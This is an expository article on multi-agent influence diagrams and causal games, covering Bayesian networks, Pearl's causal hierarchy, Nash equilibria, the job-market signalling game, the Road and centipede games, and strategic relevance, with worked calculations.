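# Multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games

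## Background: graphs, causes and games

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that represents a game, meaning a situation where each agent's result depends on what the others do. It shows what each agent decides, what it knows when deciding, and what it wants. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced MAIDs in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* as a compact way to write down and solve large games. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows also represent cause and effect, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the game from outside. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

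Outside changes to a system are hard to reason about when it contains people, firms or programs with their own aims. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a supply chain, where the damage from a breakdown at one firm depends on how the other firms adjust and whether they know about the breakdown. Standard causal models do not include agents that can adjust, and standard models of games usually leave the causal structure implicit.

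### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is an economical way to record how likely every combination of values of some variables is. It consists of a directed acyclic graph (variables joined by arrows that never lead round in a circle) and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Fox uses a well-known example from Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most of the causal theory here. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The probability of a complete description of the day is then a product with one factor per variable:

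P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

Four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables give 64 combinations. A plain table therefore needs 63 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to one), while the factorised version needs 17. A plain table over n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, so the gap widens quickly as variables are added.

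The saving comes from the missing arrows. For instance, no arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. With the d-separation test, one can read all such independences off the graph without using the probabilities. One follows every path between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, and examines each variable along the way.

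In a chain such as rain → wet → slippery, rain is informative about slipperiness until one knows whether the pavement is wet, and adds nothing after that. In the fork rain ← season → sprinkler, rain and sprinkler are correlated because both vary with the season, and they are independent once the season is known. In the collider rain → wet ← sprinkler, the two causes are independent within a season but become dependent when their common effect is observed. Suppose that within one season it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler independently runs on half, and the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of the two has happened. Learning only that the sprinkler ran leaves the chance of rain at one half. But if the pavement is wet, the chance of rain is two thirds, and learning that the sprinkler also ran lowers it back to one half.

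A set Y of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Y, or a collider whose middle variable is outside Y and has no descendant in Y. If Y blocks every path between X and Z, then Y d-separates them, and X and Z are independent given Y in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If some path stays open, X and Z are dependent given Y in at least one such distribution, though they may be independent in others where the probabilities happen to cancel.

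Colliders are common in games. A bet in a card game is a collider because the bettor's card and habits both influence it. An opponent who sees the bet and knows the habits therefore learns something about the card.

### Three kinds of causal question

Nothing so far requires the arrows to be causal. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, each needing stronger assumptions than the one before. Predictions concern what to expect after observing something. Interventions concern what follows when somebody changes something from outside. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen.

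*Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, uses a lawn to show how observations, interventions and counterfactuals differ. It rains with probability 30%, the sprinkler is on exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. If we see that the sprinkler is off, we can infer that it is raining, so the grass will be green with probability 100%. If we switch the sprinkler off ourselves, the weather is unaffected, so the probability of green grass is 30%. Now suppose the sprinkler was on and the grass turned green. The probability that it would have turned green with the sprinkler off is 0, because a running sprinkler means it was not raining.

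Pearl's notation for the intervention is do(sprinkler = off). Graphically, one deletes every arrow into the sprinkler and fixes its value, and leaves every other table alone. In the product formula the sprinkler's own factor drops out:

P(v | do(Y = y)) = product of P(v | parents of V) over all variables V outside Y, with Y held at y

This is a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces a variable's table with another, and may change the variable's parents. In Fox's illustration, the wetness of the pavement comes to depend directly on the season because a gazebo covers the pavement in some seasons.

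Either operation makes sense only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without affecting the others. A network that meets this condition is a causal Bayesian network. Observational data cannot establish the condition, because a model with an arrow from sprinkler to grass and a model with the arrow reversed can fit the same joint distribution but imply different effects of the switch.

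Counterfactuals need a structural causal model. Here all the randomness sits in background ("exogenous") variables, and every other variable is a fixed function of its parents. To answer a counterfactual question one takes three steps:

1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the background variables on what one observed. On the lawn, a running sprinkler lowers the probability of rain from 30% to 0.
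2. Action: make the change. Replace the sprinkler's rule with "off".
3. Prediction: compute the result in the altered model, using the updated background. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass is not green.

The lower levels are special cases of the same procedure. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, leaving out the action gives an ordinary prediction, and leaving out the abduction gives an ordinary intervention. (The lawn treats rain as a background variable that affects two others. Hammond, Fox and colleagues assume for simplicity that each ordinary variable has a background variable of its own, independent of the rest, so in their version rain would become an ordinary variable.)

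The procedure requires knowing the functions exactly, and in practice people often don't. Its three steps also assume that the actual and imagined worlds share their background, and that an altered law accounts for whatever differs between them. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) sets out this assumption explicitly. Everyday speech is looser, and one could reasonably reply that if the sprinkler had been off, it would have been because it was raining, so the grass would still have been green. Pearl's procedure excludes this backtracking reading, which keeps the laws and changes the weather.

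All three levels presuppose agreement on what the variables are. In the discussion under *Causality: a brief introduction*, one reader imagines a sprinkler that should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to a human eye but not to the sensor, and the grass dies. The reply is that the owner and the sensor were measuring two different variables, and that the same mismatch occurs in natural language. That seems right, but it means that whoever draws the graph must define clearly what it means to observe each variable and what it means to set it.

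### Game trees, policies and equilibrium

The traditional representation of a game that unfolds over time is a tree, called the extensive form. Play starts at the root. At each branching point, either chance or one of the agents selects a branch, and each leaf gives a payoff for every agent. An information set groups the branching points that an agent cannot tell apart when it moves.

In one example, a factory can treat its waste or dump it in a river, and an agency can send inspectors or stay away. The agency moves second without seeing what the factory did, so the agency's two branching points form a single information set. Each cell below gives the factory's payoff first.

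| | Agency inspects | Agency stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Factory treats its waste | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Factory dumps | −4, 1 | 2, −2 |

A pure policy fixes one action at each of an agent's information sets. No pair of pure policies is stable in this game. If the factory treats its waste, the agency prefers to stay home, but if the agency stays home, the factory prefers to dump. If the factory dumps, the agency prefers to inspect, and if the agency inspects, the factory prefers to treat its waste.

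A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile (one policy for each agent) in which no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing its own policy alone. If the agency inspects with probability q, the factory's expected payoff is 2(1 − q) − 4q from dumping and 0 from treating the waste. These are equal at q = 1/3. If the factory dumps with probability p, the agency's expected payoff is −(1 − p) + p from inspecting and −2p from staying away. These are equal at p = 1/4. At these probabilities neither side can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. The factory's expected payoff is 0 and the agency's is −1/2.

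This result depends heavily on what the agency knows. If a sensor in the river shows the agency whether the factory has dumped, the agency's information set splits in two, and it can inspect exactly when there has been dumping. The factory's best response to that policy is to treat its waste, and both sides get 0.

An agent can randomise in two ways, which can produce different behaviour when it has more than one decision. A behavioural policy randomises separately at each information set, while a mixed policy randomises once, before play begins, over complete pure policies. Suppose the agency must decide whether to inspect in the morning and again in the afternoon. Under a mixed policy, it can toss a single coin and inspect both times on heads and neither time on tails. If the official on duty in the afternoon remembers the morning, a behavioural policy can produce the same pattern by tossing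 the coin in the morning and copying the result in the afternoon. If the official has forgotten, no behavioural policy can produce it, because the two decisions must be randomised independently. Two tosses of a fair coin would give exactly one inspection half the time, and no other pair of odds yields the all-or-nothing pattern either.

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. Hammond and colleagues explain that a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, although one is guaranteed if every agent remembers all its past observations and choices.

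### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with decision variables, which have no probability table until the agent supplies one, and utility variables, whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Koller and Milch cite Howard and Matheson's 1984 work for the idea. An arrow into a chance or utility variable means what it means in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at its tail when choosing, and the choice can depend only on variables known in this way. Suppose a gardener decides whether to run the lawn's sprinkler, values green grass at 10 and pays 2 for water. With an arrow from rain to the sprinkler decision, the gardener waters only on dry days and expects 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 8.6. Without the arrow, the gardener has to make the same choice whatever the weather. The best choice is always to water, and the gardener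 expects 8. When an agent makes several decisions in sequence, many authors add a "no-forgetting" assumption, which *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) uses to treat earlier decisions as observations at later ones. Once the gardener has chosen a policy, the decision has a probability table like any other variable, and the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network again.

### How the two lines joined

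Koller and Milch wanted a more compact representation than game trees, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Influence diagrams had already eased this problem for a single decision-maker. According to them, Shachter saw in 1986 that the diagrams could be extended to several agents, but the idea then received little attention. La Mura's "game networks" of 2000 came close to Koller and Milch's approach. They also split a game into separate components, but with a cruder notion of which parts depend on which. A MAID assigns each decision and each utility variable to an agent and otherwise keeps the rules of an influence diagram, including the convention about arrows into decisions. In the factory game, the missing arrow from the factory's decision to the agency's replaces the information set, and installing the sensor adds that arrow.

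Koller and Milch published the journal version in 2003. Their 2001 paper had left open how MAIDs relate to stricter notions of equilibrium, and Hammond, Fox and co-authors took up that question in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). The 2023 paper then added causality.

The factory example shows why this addition is useful. Suppose the fine rises, so that a factory caught dumping gets −10 instead of −4. If both sides keep their old policies, the factory's expected payoff drops from 0 to −1/2. If both learn of the change and settle into the new equilibrium, the agency inspects with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3, the factory dumps as often as before, and its expected payoff remains 0. Both are sensible answers to the question of what a higher fine does, and they differ only in whether the agents adapt. A Bayesian network with the old policies filled in gives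 the first answer, and solving the new game from scratch gives the second. A causal game can be used to find either.

Fox arranges the resulting family of models by level of causal question and number of agents:

| | No agents | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | MAID |
| Intervention | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
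| Counterfactual | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

Each row of the table requires more knowledge of the system than the row above it, and one can still ask every question from the earlier rows. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) has since expanded on the middle row of the right-hand column by giving a set of basic interventions from which one can compose any more complicated one.

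## Multi-agent influence diagrams

Hammond and colleagues define a MAID as a pair (G, θ). G consists of a set of agents N = {1, …, n} and a directed acyclic graph over chance variables X, decision variables D and utility variables U. Each decision and each utility variable belongs to exactly one agent. The parameters θ supply a distribution Pr(V | parents of V) for every variable except the decisions. Koller and Milch also require that a utility variable has no children and that its value is a deterministic function of its parents. (In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, "MAID" means the graph alone, and the graph with its numbers is a "multi-agent influence model".)

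Splitting an agent's payoff across several utility variables often makes the tables smaller, because each part of the payoff may depend on only a few variables.

### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues use a version of Michael Spence's signalling model as their main example. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker first decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then observes the worker's education, but not their temperament, and either offers them a job or rejects them. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff first.

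| | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The MAID has five variables: temperament T, the worker's decision D¹, the firm's decision D², and the utilities U¹ and U². Arrows run from T to D¹ (the worker knows their own temperament) and from D¹ to D² (the firm sees the worker's education). U¹ has T, D¹ and D² as parents, while U² has only T and D². There is no arrow from T to D² because the hiring system cannot observe temperament, and none from D¹ to U² because the firm doesn't value a degree in itself. In a game tree, one would have to compare payoffs at the leaves to see that U² doesn't depend directly on D¹.

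One could split U¹ into a wage that depends only on D² and a cost that depends on T and D¹. The two tables would have 2 + 4 = 6 entries instead of the single table's 8.

### From policies to probabilities

A decision rule π_D(D | parents of D) is the probability table that an agent supplies for one decision. With all the rules filled in, a MAID becomes a Bayesian network, just as a single-agent influence diagram does. Its joint distribution is

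Pr^π(v) = product of Pr(v | parents of V) over chance and utility variables × product of π_D(d | parents of D) over decisions

Suppose half of the hard-working go to university and none of the lazy do, and the firm hires every graduate and four fifths of the non-graduates. The probability that a worker is hard-working, skips university and gets the job is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/5. One can also infer temperament from education. A quarter of all workers are hard-working non-graduates and half are lazy non-graduates, so a non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3. D¹ d-separates T from D², so under any policies, once we know a worker's education, learning whether the firm hired them tells us nothing more about their temperament.

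Agent i's expected utility under a policy profile π is

EUⁱ(π) = sum over U in Uⁱ of the sum over u of u · Pr^π(U = u)

Under the policies above, a hard-working graduate gets 5 − 1 = 4 and a non-graduate of either temperament expects 4/5 × 5 = 4, so the worker's expected utility is 4.

### The three families of equilibria

Those policies are in fact an equilibrium. With the prior at 1/2, Hammond and colleagues list three families:

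| Who goes to university | Graduates hired | Non-graduates hired | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | with any probability | always | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working, none of the lazy | always | with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | always | with probability at most 3/5 | 7/2 |

To derive them, let a be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and b the probability that it hires a non-graduate. Going to university raises the worker's expected wage by 5(a − b), so a hard worker benefits from going if this is above 1, and a lazy worker if it is above 2. Let μ be the probability the firm assigns to an applicant being hard-working, given their education. The firm's expected payoff is 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2 from hiring and −μ from rejecting, so it prefers to hire whenever μ is above 1/3.

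If nobody goes to university, half of the non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires every non-graduate and b = 1. A degree then cannot improve anyone's chances of being hired, whatever a is. The variable a can take any value because no graduate ever applies.

If everybody goes to university, half of the graduates are hard-working and a = 1. Lazy workers are willing to go only if 5(1 − b) is at least 2, so b is at most 3/5. The average cost of university is 3/2, so the worker's average payoff is 7/2.

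A lazy worker needs a bigger wage gain than a hard-working one to go to university, so the remaining profiles are of two kinds. In the first, a fraction x of the hard-working types go and none of the lazy types do. Every graduate is then hard-working, so a = 1. Some hard-working types go and others don't, so they must be indifferent between the two choices. This requires 5(1 − b) = 1, so b = 4/5. The firm randomises when it faces a non-graduate only if μ = 1/3 for non-graduates. Since μ = (1 − x)/(2 − x), this gives x = 1/2.

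In the other case, all the hard-working workers go to university but some or all of the lazy ones stay away. Every non-graduate is then lazy, so b = 0. At least half of the graduates are hard-working, so a = 1. A lazy worker would then get 3 from going and 0 from staying away, so all the lazy workers would go. This case therefore cannot be an equilibrium. In particular, there is no equilibrium where university perfectly separates the hard-working from the lazy.

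The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all three families, because hiring everybody is always one of its best responses and yields (3 − 2)/2. University therefore makes the worker worse off in this game without benefiting the firm. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one family over another, so a question such as "what does the worker expect to get?" has three answers without further assumptions.

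### Turning a MAID into a game tree

Koller and Milch give a procedure for converting a MAID into an ordinary game tree:

1. Keep all the decisions, and all the chance variables that some agent observes when making a decision. Leave out the rest.
2. Put these variables in an order that respects the arrows, so that a variable never comes before one of its ancestors.
3. Build the tree by branching on each variable in turn. Each node then corresponds to a partial history, a list of the values so far.
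4. Put two nodes for the same decision in one information set exactly when their histories agree on the parents of that decision.
5. Label each chance branch with its probability given the history. To compute it, fill in the decisions with any rules that give every option some probability, and run inference in the resulting Bayesian network.
6. At each leaf, write each agent's expected utility given the complete history.

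Any decision rules will do in step 5. If a decision comes before the chance variable in the order, the history includes the choice and everything the agent knew, so the rule behind the choice doesn't matter. If the decision comes after the chance variable, it cannot be an ancestor of that variable, and the history contains no evidence about the decision or its descendants, so its rule doesn't matter either.

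In the job-market game the order is T, D¹, D². The tree has two nodes for the worker, four for the firm and eight leaves. The firm's four nodes form two information sets, one for graduates and one for non-graduates. If workers did not know their own temperament, nobody would observe T, and step 1 would remove it. The tree would then have four leaves, and the leaf for "university, job" would have the average payoffs 7/2 and 1/2.

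By Koller and Milch's equivalence lemma, every policy profile gives each agent the same expected payoff in the MAID and in the tree. The agents also have the same choices in both, because each information set corresponds to one decision context. The two therefore have the same Nash equilibria. The lemma doesn't cover the game's structure, and *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* notes that the shortened tree may not contain enough information to recover the original MAID. For example, the four-leaf tree leaves out temperament, so we can't use it to work out what would happen if more workers were hard-working.

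Converting a tree to a MAID requires information that the tree does not contain. The worker's two nodes represent one real-world choice, made by a hard-working or a lazy person, but in the tree they are just two branching points. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask the modeller to group such nodes into "intervention sets". All nodes in a set must have the same number of branches, and no path through the tree may pass through a set twice. Given these sets, their procedure produces a unique MAID. Without them, the modeller can treat every information set and chance node as a separate variable, which gives a correct but larger MAID. The conversion can introduce decision contexts that never arise in play. Apart from what policies prescribe in those contexts, the Nash equilibria of the tree and the MAID again coincide, and the paper has related results for stricter kinds of equilibrium.

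### The Road game

Koller and Milch use a game about land to measure how compact a MAID can be. A road is being built from north to south, and n agents own plots along its two sides. When the road reaches an agent's plot, the agent decides what to build. The agent's payoff depends on that building, on private information about what the land is suited to, and on the buildings to the north, south and across the road. The agent can see the two plots immediately to the north, one on each side of the road, but nothing further north. It also can't see what the neighbours across the road or to the south will build.

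The MAID has n chance variables, n decisions and n utility variables. Each decision has at most three parents and each utility variable has at most five, so the size of the MAID grows linearly with n. A game tree has to branch on all 2n chance variables and decisions. If each has three possible values, the tree has 3²ⁿ leaves.

With four agents, each has one neighbour across the road and one to the north or south. Each utility table then has 3⁴ = 81 entries, and with the probabilities of the private information the MAID needs 336 numbers. The tree has 6,561 leaves with four payoffs each. With 34 agents the MAID needs fewer than 8,000 numbers, while the tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves, or about 2.8 × 10³². (Koller and Milch did solve the 34-agent game, by breaking it into small pieces.)

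The strategic form, a single table with one entry for every combination of pure policies, is much larger than the tree. Every agent except the first two observes three variables with three values each, and so has 27 decision contexts and 3²⁷ pure policies. The first two agents observe only their private information and have 3³ pure policies each. For n agents this gives (3²⁷)ⁿ⁻² × (3³)² entries, and for four agents 3⁶⁰, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸. The 2001 symposium paper contains this formula but prints the result as about 4.7 × 10²⁷, which is 3⁵⁸ and too small by a factor of nine. The error doesn't affect the argument, since either table is far too large to write down. However, the tree is the fairer comparison, because some algorithms work on it directly and 6,561 leaves is not many for a computer.

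The saving depends on each agent observing few variables and affecting few other agents. If each agent could see everything built so far to the north, the MAID's tables would stay the same size, but the last of 34 agents would need a decision rule covering 3³³ contexts.

A racing game in *Putting MAIDs in Context* (Crowley, 2004) shows the other limit. In every round, each driver picks one of three cars, and everyone's finishing position depends on all the cars chosen. For three drivers and three rounds, Crowley counts 459 table entries, compared with about 3.9 × 10⁸ leaves in the game tree. But Crowley multiplies by the number of parents instead of the number of combinations of their values. A utility with four three-valued parents has 81 rows, not 12. The corrected total is 5,184, which is still tiny compared with the tree. This total grows only linearly with the number of rounds, but it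 grows exponentially with the number of drivers, rather than quadratically as Crowley claims.

### When the tree is smaller

Koller and Milch point out that a naive MAID can also be exponentially larger than the tree. This happens in asymmetric games, where earlier events determine who moves next, what their options are, or whether there is a next move. Each branch of a tree can continue in its own way, whereas every variable in a MAID exists in every run of the game.

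Crowley illustrates the problem with the centipede game. Two players alternate for up to six turns, and at each turn the mover can end the game or pass, so the game tree has only seven leaves. In the obvious MAID, each turn has a utility variable that depends on all the decisions so far, so the table for the last one has 2⁶ = 64 rows. Only the two rows where all five earlier moves were passes matter. Each further turn adds one leaf to the tree but doubles the size of the last table.

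Crowley's second example is less convincing because it underestimates the size of the game tree. In a television contest, players on an island repeatedly vote somebody off, so who votes in later rounds depends on earlier ballots. Crowley estimates that the tree has on the order of n! leaves and concludes that the MAID is larger. But n! is roughly the number of orders in which players can leave, and the tree must branch on every ballot. If four players can vote for anyone still on the island, the first two rounds alone have 4⁴ × 3³ = 6,912 possible combinations of ballots, whereas 4! is 24.

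Better modelling can sometimes keep the utility tables small. In the centipede game, a modeller can add a chance variable at each turn that records whether the game is still running. Each utility then depends only on that variable and the current move, so its table has four rows however long the game is. This works because one yes-or-no fact summarises the history, which is not possible in many games.

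The more general remedy is to store each distribution as a small tree instead of a table, so that it branches on a variable only where the variable matters. Koller and Milch suggested a similar approach, and Crowley developed it for MAIDs. In the centipede game, three small trees with 21 leaves in total replace the largest table. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* claims that with such trees a MAID never needs more space than the game tree, and often needs exponentially less. This answers the objection about storage, but the graph still has arrows from every earlier decision. Because d-separation uses only the arrows, it misses any independence that holds only in some branches. The same paper acknowledges that game trees are sometimes better suited to asymmetric problems.

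### Other compact representations

Graphical games, which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in 2001, use the fact that an agent's payoff may depend on only a few other agents. Each node of the graph is an agent, and each agent's payoff table covers only its own action and those of its neighbours. With n agents, m actions each and at most d neighbours per agent, the tables have at most n · mᵈ⁺¹ entries in total, compared with n · mⁿ for the full strategic form. However, basic graphical games cover only a single simultaneous move. Representing the Road game in this format would require treating a complete policy as a single action, which would give most agents 3²⁷ actions.

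La Mura's game networks, like MAIDs, use independence among both probabilities and payoffs. Koller and Milch consider the networks' notion of strategic independence cruder than that of MAIDs because it has no direction. In the river example with a sensor, the factory has to anticipate how the agency will respond, but the agency only has to react to what the sensor shows. An undirected notion shows only that the two decisions are connected, so one has to solve them together. With a directed notion, one can solve for the agency first and then for the factory.

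Action-graph games capture a kind of structure that a plain MAID misses, in which payoffs can depend on how many agents take an action but not on which ones. Suppose ten commuters choose among three routes, and the delay on a route depends only on how many people take it. Any commuter can slow down any other, so a graphical game or a MAID with one utility variable per commuter needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries for each commuter. An action-graph game has a node for each route and needs only the delay for one to ten users of each route, which makes 30 numbers in total. Temporal action-graph games add a sequence of moves, chance events and observations. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* describes them as similar to MAIDs but potentially more compact where agents are interchangeable in this way, or where a payoff depends on some variables only in certain contexts. Hammond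 and colleagues observe that most such formats were motivated by faster computation, and that none of them includes a rigorous treatment of causality.

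## Strategic relevance and s-reachability

An agent choosing the best rule for one decision usually has to know some of the other decision rules in the game, but often not all of them. In the river game, for example, the agency needs to know the factory's policy only if there is no sensor. Koller and Milch call a decision D′ strategically relevant to a decision D if finding the best rule at D requires considering the rule at D′. They also give a test that detects possible relevance from the graph alone.

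### The definition

A rule δ for decision D is optimal for a policy profile π if no other rule at D would give the agent higher expected utility with the other rules in π held fixed. Koller and Milch (2001) count D′ as relevant to D if there are two profiles that differ only at D′, and some rule for D is optimal for one but not the other.

This wording counts too many decisions as relevant. Suppose the river has a sensor and the factory always treats its waste. The agency gets 0 if it never inspects. It also gets 0 if it inspects exactly when the sensor shows dumping, because the sensor never does. Both rules are optimal. Now suppose the factory switches to always dumping. Never inspecting yields −2, while following the sensor yields 1. "Never inspect" is no longer optimal, so under the 2001 definition the factory's decision is relevant to the agency's. But the agency can work out that it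 should inspect only after dumping without knowing the factory's policy. The problem arises because "never inspect" includes a poor choice for a context that originally had probability zero, so that choice did not lower the agency's expected payoff.

The later definition, which Hammond and colleagues also use, has an extra clause to exclude such cases. D′ is strategically relevant (or s-relevant) to D if there are two policy profiles π and π′ and a rule δ for D such that:

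1. δ is optimal for π.
2. π and π′ differ only at D′.
3. δ is not optimal for π′, and neither is any rule that agrees with δ in every decision context that has positive probability under π.

In the sensor example, the sensor always shows no dumping when the factory treats its waste, and in that context "never inspect" and "follow the sensor" agree. "Follow the sensor" is also optimal when the factory dumps. Condition 3 therefore fails, so the factory's decision is not relevant to the agency's.

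Both Hammond and colleagues and *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* print condition 3 with π′ in place of π at the end. Taken literally, that would make the clause redundant. Rules that agree in every context that can arise under π′ have the same expected utility under π′, so if δ is not optimal under π′, none of them is. The clause excludes the sensor case only if it refers to π, the first profile.

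### From optimal rules to a test on the graph

Let U_D be the agent's own utility variables that are descendants of D. The choice at D cannot affect the agent's other utility variables, so we can ignore them. The part of the agent's expected utility that depends on δ is

sum over contexts pa of P(pa) · sum over options d of δ(d | pa) · Q(d, pa)

where Q(d, pa) is the expected total of the variables in U_D, given that the agent is in context pa and chooses d:

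Q(d, pa) = sum over U in U_D of the sum over u of u · P(U = u | d, pa)

D cannot influence its own parents, so P(pa) is the same for every δ. We can therefore maximise in each context separately. A rule is optimal exactly when, in every context with positive probability, it picks only options with the highest Q.

The probability of a context matters here only through whether it is zero, and the extra clause in the definition removes even that influence. So D′ can be relevant to D only if changing the rule at D′ can change P(U = u | d, pa) for some U in U_D.

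This problem is familiar from Bayesian networks, where a variable Z is a requisite probability node for a query P(X | Y) if changing Z's table alone can change the answer. In the wet-pavement example, the chance of rain given a wet pavement was two thirds when the sprinkler ran on half of all days, but would be 1 if it never ran. The sprinkler's table is therefore requisite for P(rain | wet), even though the sprinkler has no effect on the rain.

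Koller and Milch take their test for requisite nodes from work by Geiger, Verma and Pearl in 1990. The test adds a dummy parent Ẑ to Z, whose values stand for the different tables that Z might have. Z is requisite exactly when some path from Ẑ to X is open given Y. The dummy is needed because seeing the value of Z is different from knowing its table. For example, an agent may see what another agent did without knowing the rule behind it.

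Now let Z be the decision D′, let X be the agent's downstream utilities, and let Y be what the agent knows together with what it chooses. This gives the definition of s-reachability:

A decision D′ is s-reachable from a decision D if, after adding a new parent D̂′ to D′, there is an open path from D̂′ to some variable in U_D, given D and the parents of D.

The Bayes-Ball algorithm finds every decision s-reachable from a given decision D in time linear in the size of the graph. Repeating it for each decision takes at most quadratic time.

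### Five small graphs

Koller and Milch illustrate the test with five games in which agent a makes decision D and agent b makes decision D′. C is a chance variable.

| Game | Arrows | Is D′ relevant to D? | Is D relevant to D′? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | D → D′; D and D′ → both utilities | Yes | No |
| Observed intermediate variable | D → C → D′; C and D′ → both utilities | Yes | No |
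| Simultaneous moves | D and D′ → both utilities | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneous moves, with a unaffected by b | D → both utilities; D′ → b's utility only | No | Yes |
| Card game | C → D → D′; C, D and D′ → both utilities | Yes | Yes |

With perfect information, as in the river game with a perfect sensor, agent a chooses D before agent b chooses D′. Agent a can't observe D′, so the path D̂′ → D′ → a's utility is open. Agent b observes D, which blocks every path from D̂ to b's utility because each is a chain through D.

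In the game with an intermediate variable, agent b sees C but not D. Because b's utility depends on D only through C, observing C blocks every path from D̂ to that utility. A direct arrow from D to b's utility would change this. Suppose the river sensor is wrong one time in five and the agency's payoff depends on whether the factory actually dumped. The path D̂ → D → b's utility is then open, and the agency needs to know the factory's policy to interpret the reading. With the earlier payoffs, inspecting is better whenever the probability of dumping is above 1/4. After a "dirty" reading, this holds if the factory dumps more than 1/13 of the time, and after a "clean" reading, only if it dumps more than 4/7 of the time.

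When the agents move simultaneously and each cares what the other does, as in the original river game, both paths are open. But simultaneous moves don't always produce mutual relevance. If there were no fine for dumping, the factory would get 2 from dumping, whatever the agency did. The factory could then choose without considering the agency's policy, while the agency would still need to know the factory's. On the graph, the only route from D̂′ towards a's utility is blocked both at b's utility, which is an unobserved collider, and at D, which a knows.

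In the card game, agent a sees a card C and decides whether to bet (D), and agent b sees the bet but not the card before choosing D′. Unlike under perfect information, D is relevant to D′ even though b observes it, because D has another parent, the card. Observing the collider D opens the path D̂ → D ← C → b's utility, so b needs to know a's rule to infer what the bet reveals about the card.

For example, suppose high and low cards are equally likely, and each player has already put 1 into the pot. Agent a always bets 1 more with a high card, and bluffs with a fraction x of low cards. If b folds, b loses 1. If b calls, b loses 2 to a high card and wins 2 against a low one. Calling is therefore better if the probability of a high card given a bet is below 3/4. This probability is 1/(1 + x), so b should call only if a bluffs with more than a third of low cards. If b could also see the card,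 C would block the path, and a's rule would no longer affect b's best choice.

The job-market game has the same structure, except that it has no arrow from education to the firm's utility, so each decision is again relevant to the other.

### The Tree Killer game

Koller and Milch introduce MAIDs with a story about two neighbours. Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her with a view of the ocean. She considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden that blocks the view. Bob can't tell whether Alice has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to make it less likely to die over the winter. Alice must then decide about the patio before the weather gets cold. She knows whether a tree doctor came, but can't observe the tree's health directly.

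Alice's decisions are PoisonTree and BuildPatio, and Bob's is CallTreeDoctor. The chance variables are TreeSick, which depends on PoisonTree, and TreeDead, which depends on TreeSick and CallTreeDoctor. Bob cares about the doctor's fee and whether the tree dies. Alice's main utility variable depends on BuildPatio and TreeDead. BuildPatio has incoming arrows from CallTreeDoctor and from PoisonTree, since Alice remembers whether she poisoned the tree.

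Neither of Alice's decisions is relevant to Bob's. He sees TreeSick, which blocks the path from PoisonTree to TreeDead and his utility, and BuildPatio affects only Alice's utility.

At BuildPatio, Alice knows her own earlier choice, so her rule at PoisonTree is irrelevant. But Bob's rule is relevant, for the same reason as in the card game. If we write D̂ for the new parent of CallTreeDoctor, the open path is

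D̂ → CallTreeDoctor ← TreeSick → TreeDead → Alice's utility

Alice sees that the doctor came but doesn't know why. Suppose she poisoned the tree, and it then had a 1/2 chance of falling sick. A healthy tree survives the winter, and a sick one dies with probability 4/5 without a doctor and 2/5 with one. The patio is worth 2 to her if the tree dies and −1 if it survives, so she should build if the probability of death is above 1/3. If Bob calls the doctor only for a sick tree, the tree will die with probability 2/5, and Alice should build. If Bob calls the doctor whether or not the tree is sick, the probability is only 1/5, and she should not.

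PoisonTree depends on every other decision, because whether poisoning is worthwhile depends on whether Bob will save the tree and whether Alice will build a patio from which to enjoy the view. Both paths are open because Alice knows neither decision when she chooses whether to poison the tree.

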